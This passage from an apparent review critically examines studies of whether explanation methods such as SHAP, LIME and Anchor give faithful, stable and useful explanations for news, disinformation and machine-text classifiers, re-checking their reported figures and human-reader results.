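Classifiers trained on the same corpus can have different top words, as Li and colleagues found with reviews. In *Explanation Variability in Text Classification*, Bogaert, Escouflaire and colleagues (2026) trained CamemBERT, a French model related to BERT, 100 times on the same 8,000 Belgian press articles to separate news from opinion, changing only the random seed. They explained every model's predictions on ten short excerpts from the same newspapers and broadcaster.

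The study used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the network and divides it among the words. This method always gives the same result for the same model and text, so repeated runs add no noise. For each excerpt, the study correlated each model's explanation with the average of the other models' explanations. With enough words included, the correlation levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news but only 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion.

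The correlation between two individual explanations is lower than these figures, because averaging removes much of the variation. If every pair of explanations has a correlation of ρ, one explanation has a correlation of about $\sqrt{\rho}$ with the average of many others. The values for opinion therefore correspond to correlations of 0.16 to 0.25 between two models' explanations, and those for news to 0.36 to 0.64.

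All 100 models agreed on the label for eight of the ten excerpts. For one opinion excerpt, 43 models predicted opinion and 57 predicted news, though all 42 human readers called it opinion. The two groups' most important words hardly overlapped. Explanations for the news predictions highlighted *autorise* ("allows"), a verb inside a quotation, while those for the opinion predictions highlighted *raison*, from a phrase meaning "to be right to". An editor with only one of these models would see one label and one set of highlighted words, and could not tell that another training run could have changed both.

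The study doesn't report how confident the models were, so individual scores may not have been near 0.5 despite this split. It also used neither LIME nor SHAP. But it is direct evidence from journalism that large differences can arise without a domain shift. A comparison of separately trained classifiers should include several training runs per corpus and check whether explanations differ more between corpora than between runs on the same corpus. This matters most for classifiers that use individual words, since rankings of 30 broad features, as in the AI-text study, may be more stable.

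### Propaganda news with different held-out sources

Faye, Icard and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable News or Propagandist News?*, studied 4,223 English articles, mostly about the war in Ukraine, from propaganda sites and mainstream outlets. Their hybrid classifier combines a numerical summary of an article's words with its genre, its topic and counts of 23 persuasion techniques, such as loaded language. A text-only version uses only the numerical summary.

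The articles were divided into training and test sets in four ways. One split was random, and one held out whole sources. The political split used mostly left-leaning mainstream outlets for training and right-leaning ones for testing. The credibility split used high-credibility mainstream outlets for training and low-credibility ones for testing.

The text-only classifier's accuracy was 79% on the random and political splits and 21% on the other two. These two figures add up to 100%, and the F1 scores of 0.885 and 0 match a classifier that labels everything propaganda on two splits and everything reliable on the others. The classifier apparently never learned to tell the classes apart, even on the random split, so unfamiliar sources don't seem to explain the drop in accuracy. An earlier word-counting model reached 98.5% on the same English collection, so the articles themselves are easy to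 separate.

The hybrid's scores also need care because the tests may have been much smaller than a tenth of the collection, which would be about 422 articles. Every accuracy in the results table is a multiple of 1/73, which would fit a test set of 58 propaganda articles and 15 reliable ones. If each test did use 73 articles, the accuracy and F1 together determine how many articles of each class the hybrid labelled correctly.

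| Split | Text-only accuracy | Hybrid accuracy | Propaganda recognised, of 58 | Reliable news recognised, of 15 | Largest SHAP share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 79% | 78% | 56 | 1 | words |
| Source | 21% | 79% | 57 | 1 | mixed |
| Political | 79% | 70% | 49 | 2 | mixed |
| Credibility | 21% | 79% | 50 | 8 | persuasion techniques |

The SHAP shares describe the hybrid classifier, not the text-only one. The summary of the words contributed most on the random split, while persuasion techniques became more important on the credibility split. Faye and colleagues conclude that the added features help the classifier generalise. That conclusion fits the credibility split, where the hybrid recognised about half of the reliable articles, but not the source split, where it still labelled nearly everything propaganda.

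The change in shares can't be attributed to unfamiliar articles either, because Faye and colleagues trained a new classifier for each split. Their calculation could also understate a group of features' influence. For each article, they added up the SHAP values within a group and took the absolute value of the total. If the 300 numbers that summarise the words had SHAP values with opposite signs, these would cancel out and the group's share would shrink, even if the classifier used those numbers heavily. The researchers could isolate the effect of the shift by explaining one of these classifiers on both familiar and held-out articles.

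### Rank correlation is not explanation quality

In *Cross-Domain Faithfulness Evaluation of SHAP and Attention-Based Explanations in Transformer NLP Models* (2026), Firmawan and Darnoto tested whether explanations stay faithful and stable when the domain changes. They trained four transformers (the type of network that includes BERT) once on film reviews and once on social-media posts labelled as hate speech or not. They then masked the words that SHAP or attention ranked highest and measured the average change in confidence. The table gives this change in percentage points for the top five words, and the study's rank correlations.

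| Classifier | SHAP removal, reviews | SHAP removal, posts | Attention removal, reviews | Attention removal, posts | SHAP correlation | Attention correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 42.7 | 33.8 | 28.4 | 21.3 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| RoBERTa | 47.1 | 37.4 | 31.7 | 23.5 | 0.58 | 0.39 |
| DistilBERT | 38.5 | 30.2 | 26.1 | 19.7 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| DeBERTa | 49.3 | 39.8 | 33.2 | 25.1 | 0.55 | 0.36 |

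SHAP did better than attention on both datasets, but neither was compared with a random baseline. The lower scores on posts don't show that domain shift harmed the explanations, because each classifier was tested on the kind of text it was trained on. The posts average 21 tokens and the reviews 231, so masking five tokens removes about a quarter of a post but only 2% of a review. The smaller change on posts is therefore surprising. One possible reason is that most posts are not hate speech, and masking words in a harmless post usually leaves it harmless.

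The hate-speech accuracies also look wrong. Only 5.8% of the posts are hate speech, so labeling every post "not hate speech" would be 94% accurate, yet all four transformers scored between 85% and 91%. DeBERTa's F1 is reported as an average of 0.898 over the two labels, but its accuracy of 91.3% and this class balance allow at most about 0.76.

For the correlations, Firmawan and Darnoto wrote 50 neutral sentences, such as "This situation seems difficult to understand." Their method section describes the correlation as agreement between SHAP's and attention's word rankings. But that would give one number per classifier, and the results table has separate ones for SHAP and attention. The numbers more likely measure how similarly the review and hate-speech versions of a classifier ranked the words under the same explainer.

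Neither version of the measure shows how good the explanations are. SHAP and attention could agree and both be wrong. A faithful explainer should often rank words differently for a review classifier and a hate-speech classifier, because they are trained for different tasks. DeBERTa has the lowest correlations and the highest accuracy, which might simply mean that its two versions learned their separate tasks better.

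Another problem is that the attributions for the neutral sentences may be tiny, because the researchers avoided words that express sentiment or hate. A rank correlation gives the order of tiny attributions as much weight as the order of large ones.

### Using explanations to find unreliable cues

A better test of an explanation's usefulness is whether acting on it improves the classifier on other corpora. In *Enhancing Disinformation Detection with Explainable AI and Named Entity Replacement*, González Silot, Martínez Cámara and colleagues (2025) applied this test to a RoBERTa-based classifier of COVID-19 tweets. SHAP showed that the classifier relied on fragments of the placeholder for web links and on names such as "CDC". After they removed links, hashtags, emoticons and user names, the classifier still relied on names such as "Rwanda" and "Netflix", so they also replaced each name with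 its category, such as person or location.

They then applied the same cleaning to three COVID-19 datasets, training on each in turn and testing on all three. The table gives F1 averaged over the two labels.

| Training data | Test data | Before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | Constraint | 0.985 | 0.970 |
| Constraint | CTF | 0.315 | 0.540 |
| Constraint | COVID-19 Fake News | 0.550 | 0.590 |
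| CTF | CTF | 0.965 | 0.965 |
| CTF | Constraint | 0.261 | 0.663 |
| CTF | COVID-19 Fake News | 0.310 | 0.419 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | COVID-19 Fake News | 0.991 | 0.903 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | CTF | 0.542 | 0.529 |
| COVID-19 Fake News | Constraint | 0.254 | 0.667 |

F1 rose in five of the six tests on another dataset, by an average of 0.20 over all six. González Silot and colleagues report an average improvement of 66%, but this is a relative figure, which exaggerates gains from low starting scores. The average also includes a mistaken value of 1.29% for the rise from 0.310 to 0.419, which should be 35%.

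Two of the starting scores on Constraint, 0.261 and 0.254, are lower than the 0.32 or more that a classifier would get by giving every tweet the same label. These classifiers were often systematically wrong, possibly because some cues pointed to "real" in one dataset and "fake" in another. If so, a faithful explanation would have highlighted the same cues on the unfamiliar tweets. The researchers did not explain any predictions on the other datasets, so this is a guess.

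The gains support using in-domain explanations to look for cues that may fail elsewhere, but they don't show how much SHAP contributed. Removing links and user names is a common cleaning step that a developer might have chosen without SHAP. The researchers also cleaned the test tweets, which made the datasets more alike. Training on cleaned data and testing on unaltered tweets would help separate these effects, as would comparing the gains with those from removing words that SHAP ranked as unimportant.

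## Tests with known answers and with human readers

Removal scores and comparisons between corpora are hard to interpret because nobody knows which words the classifier relied on. Researchers can avoid this problem by building texts in which the important words should be in a known place. They can also test whether people who see the explanations get better at predicting what the classifier will do.

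In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) evaluated LIME, SHAP and Anchor using both tests with known answers and tests with human readers. The classifiers they explained detect whether a person or a machine wrote a text. The texts were 305 responses to questions about finance, medicine and computer science, rather than news articles. Each was 50 to 150 words long, and half were written by people and half by ChatGPT.

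The first detector is a RoBERTa model that Guo and colleagues trained on the collection the answers came from, and its accuracy was 0.99. Solaiman and colleagues trained the second from the same base model, but on web pages and the output of GPT-2, an older language model. This detector is the out-of-domain case, and its accuracy was 0.92. The third, DetectGPT, needs no training. It compares the probability of a text under a language model with the probabilities of slightly rewritten copies. A cut-down version of DetectGPT had an accuracy of 0.74.

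This design keeps the texts fixed and changes the classifier, so any difference between the first two detectors could also come from other details of their training. The shift is also mild, since a loss of seven points is small compared with what many classifiers lose on unfamiliar news.

### Documents with a built-in answer

The hybrid-document test comes from *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018). Schoenegger and colleagues randomly selected sentences from human and machine answers and joined them into new texts. If a detector labels such a text "machine", the machine-written sentences presumably caused the label, so a faithful explainer should give its highest score to a word from one of them. The test score is the share of hybrids where it does. Anchor doesn't rank words, so it is scored by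 the share of its rule's words that come from sentences matching the label.

The test needs no human annotators, who can miss cues that a classifier uses. Poerner and colleagues give the example of the surname Kolstad, which an annotator left unmarked although 11 of its 13 appearances in a collection of newsgroup posts are in posts about electronics.

| Explainer | In-domain detector | Out-of-domain detector | DetectGPT | Average |
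|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.812 | 0.631 | 0.635 | 0.692 |
| Anchor | 0.681 | 0.492 | 0.596 | 0.589 |
| Random | 0.635 | 0.484 | 0.577 | 0.565 |
| LIME | 0.605 | 0.402 | 0.631 | 0.546 |

SHAP's faithfulness score is 0.18 lower for the out-of-domain detector than for the in-domain one, but the random score is also 0.15 lower, so SHAP's lead over random words shrinks only from 0.18 to 0.15. Anchor's lead almost disappears. LIME scores significantly below random for the out-of-domain detector (p = 0.004), but not on average.

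The random scores also cast doubt on the test itself. A randomly chosen word counts as correct if it comes from the predicted class, so the random score is the average share of words that come from that class. For the out-of-domain detector, this share was 0.484, slightly less than half, which is surprising if the sentences of that class caused the label.

A few distinctive sentences could have outweighed a larger number of bland ones, but the detector may also have reacted to the jumble of unrelated sentences. Schoenegger and colleagues report that inserting random words makes a text look more human to these detectors, probably because it becomes less coherent. If the jumble determined the label, even a perfectly faithful explainer could fail, and LIME's 0.402 would be weaker evidence against it than it appears.

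Poerner and colleagues trust comparisons between explainers more than the absolute scores, because a positive review can contain negative sentences and nearly always contains neutral ones. Hybrids of real and fake news would have the same problem, since unreliable sites also print many accurate sentences.

LIME's general approach can work on hybrids, despite its low scores here. Poerner and colleagues tested LIMSSE, a variant that gives the classifier strings of one to six consecutive words instead of texts with words removed at random. Across five kinds of neural network, LIMSSE scored 0.91 to 0.94 on Yelp reviews, where choosing words at random scored about 0.7, and 0.83 to 0.89 on newsgroup posts, where it scored about 0.2. A version of LIMSSE that used only the classifier's labels, as Anchor does, scored 0.78 to 0.84 on both datasets.

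LIMSSE used 3,000 fragments per text. Schoenegger and colleagues gave LIME only 1,000 altered copies per text, or 500 for DetectGPT, to match SHAP's running time. They also limited Anchor's search and lowered its precision target to 75%, because the default version often failed to finish a text within an hour. LIME and Anchor might do better with more computing time.

A second test has a more certain answer. Schoenegger and colleagues kept the beginning of each text and had a small language model write new endings until the detector changed its label. Since the beginning is the same in both versions, the new ending must have caused the change. Its words should score higher, on average, than those of either the beginning or the old ending.

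In the pooled published results for these two checks, SHAP passed 94% of the time for the out-of-domain detector and 83% for the in-domain one. LIME passed 68% and 62% of the time, and random scores passed about half the time. Neither explainer did worse on the out-of-domain detector, which is further evidence that SHAP's lower hybrid score is due more to the hybrids than to SHAP.

### Explanations of wrong labels

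Classifiers make many more mistakes on unfamiliar news, and editors especially need to understand the wrong labels. Schoenegger and colleagues usefully report removal results separately for texts that the detectors had labelled wrongly. They masked the ten tokens that each explainer ranked highest and counted how often the label became correct.

Masking ten random tokens corrected 75% of the errors, compared with 62% for SHAP's tokens and 57% for LIME's, so neither explainer did better than random. Masking Anchor's tokens corrected all of them. However, only Anchor rules with at least ten tokens can supply ten to mask, so this figure may come from very few texts.

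Only 105 of the 915 predictions were wrong. DetectGPT made 78 of these errors, the out-of-domain detector 24 and the in-domain detector 3. All but three of DetectGPT's errors were in the same direction. If masking pushes texts towards the other label regardless of which words are masked, it will correct nearly all of these errors, and random masking will look like a good explanation.

The results for correctly labelled texts support this suspicion. Masking ten tokens changed about half of those labels, whether the tokens were chosen by SHAP, by LIME or at random. The detectors seem to react strongly to masking itself, so the result for wrong labels is weak evidence against LIME and SHAP, and it doesn't support them either.

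### Running the same explanation twice

To measure repeatability, Schoenegger and colleagues explained each text five times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 when all five explanations match and 0 when they agree only by chance. The average alpha was 0.695 for SHAP, 0.160 for Anchor and 0.136 for LIME.

SHAP scored a perfect 1 for both RoBERTa detectors but 0.084 for DetectGPT, so its average doesn't describe any of the three. The version of SHAP in this study makes no random draws, so it gives the same explanation every time if the classifier gives the same output. DetectGPT's output varies from run to run because it randomly rewrites each text before scoring it.

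LIME scored 0.204 for the out-of-domain detector and 0.179 for the in-domain one, so LIME was no less repeatable out of domain. The number of altered copies probably matters more. Using LIME's default of 5,000 copies instead of 1,000 should reduce the random error in its weights by a factor of about √5, or 2.2.

A tool can also look more repeatable than it is. Schoenegger (2024), in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that LIME's explanations agreed more across slightly edited versions of a text (0.459) than across repeated runs on the identical text (0.192). This is probably because the program reset its random number generator before explaining each edited version, so LIME masked mostly the same positions every time. A newsroom tool with a fixed random seed would show an editor the same highlights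 on every run, even if another seed would have produced quite different ones.

### Predicting what a detector will do

Schoenegger and colleagues also recruited 36 computer science students, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. Each student saw one explainer and one detector and went through four phases.

The students first looked at 18 texts with the detector's labels, then guessed how the detector would label 18 other texts. Next, they saw the first 18 again, this time with explanations, andguessed the labels of the second 18 again. The students never saw explanations for the texts they had to guess, so they could improve only by learning something general about the detector. To give them a fair chance, the researchers paired texts whose explanations were similar.

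The students also rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on whether it helped them understand the label and whether it would help them predict other labels.

| Explainer | Correct guesses before | Correct guesses after | p | Understand the label | Help with predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.741 | 0.644 | 0.006 | 3.60 | 3.31 |
| SHAP | 0.755 | 0.778 | 0.551 | 3.06 | 2.84 |
| Anchor | 0.694 | 0.699 | 1.000 | 2.57 | 2.51 |

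LIME's users rated its explanations the most useful, but they got worse at predicting the detector's output, making 21 fewer correct guesses out of 216. SHAP's users made five more correct guesses and Anchor's users made one more, but these increases could easily be chance.

The p-value for LIME is probably too low, because the test treats the 216 guesses as independent although only 12 people made them. Still, the drop appeared with all three detectors. The study had no group that guessed twice without seeing explanations, so practice or tiredness could have affected all the results. The comparison between explainers is therefore more reliable than the change measured for any one of them.

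The mismatch between ratings and results was most striking for the out-of-domain detector. The four students who saw LIME's explanations of it gave the highest ratings of any group, averaging 4.00 for understanding the label, but their correct guesses fell from 68% to 57%. This was also the detector for which LIME scored below random on the hybrid documents. SHAP and Anchor users each gained one correct guess out of 72 with this detector, compared with five and four respectively for the in-domain one. With four people in each group, these differences are only suggestive.

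Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that length partly explains the mismatch. LIME listed only the ten most influential words, while SHAP scored every word. They could not test this, because each person saw only one method. The thesis adds that LIME shows its scores in a bar chart, which is probably more familiar than SHAP's display. People may also treat a short list as a simple rule to apply to the next text, which would do harm if the list changes from run to run. This last explanation is a guess.

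The thesis advises against giving these combinations of detectors and explainers to untrained users, but recommends SHAP for researchers who want to inspect a model or dataset. It notes that researchers can study as many explanations as they like, whereas the students saw 18 and spent little time on them.

### When the classifier is wrong or unsure

Noticing that a classifier's label is wrong is a different skill from predicting the label. In *ExaGPT*, Koike, Kaneko and colleagues (2025) tested how well people notice wrong labels, using four annotators with backgrounds in language technology. The annotators saw a detector's verdict on whether a person or a machine had written a text, along with the evidence for that verdict, and judged whether it was correct. Half of the verdicts were wrong, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

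The annotators were right 47.9% of the time with SHAP explanations of a RoBERTa detector. They did best, at 61.5%, with ExaGPT, a detector that retrieves similar passages from texts known to be written by humans or machines. Each figure comes from 96 texts and has a margin of error of about ten points, so ExaGPT's lead over SHAP is not certain. The texts came from Wikipedia, Reddit, WikiHow and arXiv, and the detectors had been trained on the same kinds of text.

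Even if the SHAP explanations were faithful, a reader who doesn't already know what machine-written text looks like has nothing to check the highlighted words against. The retrieved passages give the reader something to compare the text with.

The results for news are similar in direction. *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023) compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME and SHAP, with 180 people, and its subtitle describes the benefits as modest. In *Beyond Transparency* (2025), Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues showed 406 people an AI system's truthfulness ratings of news stories, either alone, with highlights or with written explanations. People found the explained versions clearer and more useful, but their performance did not improve consistently. Schmitt and colleagues also warn that explanations can cause overconfidence. The highlights marked emotional language and claims worth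 checking, so they were not LIME or SHAP attributions.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested wrong and uncertain verdicts most directly in *Show me the evidence*. They showed 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with a verdict from the language model Qwen2.5-14B, a certainty score and two documents of evidence. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong, and half had a certainty below 50%. The score can fall below 50% even with two labels because it is not the probability of the predicted label.

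One group saw written explanations of the verdict. A second group saw explanations of the model's uncertainty, which showed where the claim and the evidence agreed or conflicted. A control group saw only the verdict and the score. The table shows how often each group used the verdict.

| Verdicts | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
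| Wrong | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| High certainty | 64.5% | 65.6% | 57.9% |
| Low certainty | 43.8% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

Participants used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones, and they relied less on uncertain verdicts. The explanations did not significantly change either pattern, but participants rated both kinds as more helpful than no explanation. The study used only eight claims, so the difference between high and low certainty could partly reflect the claims themselves.

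Some participants found the explanations of uncertainty contradictory and confusing. One example involved the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. The model correctly judged the claim false, with a certainty of 31%. One reason in the explanation was that "expended to" in the evidence matched "invested in building" in the claim. A list of small agreements and conflicts may accurately describe an uncertain prediction but do little to help a reader decide what to do.

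These were written explanations that the researchers had lightly edited, so the results may not carry over to highlighted words. The evidence was also easily available, which may have made the explanations less important. In the control group, 83% of participants opened every document, compared with 55% to 57% of those who saw explanations. Warren and colleagues suggest that the explanation often gave people enough to decide, which would be a problem for a newsroom if the explanation left out something important in the documents.
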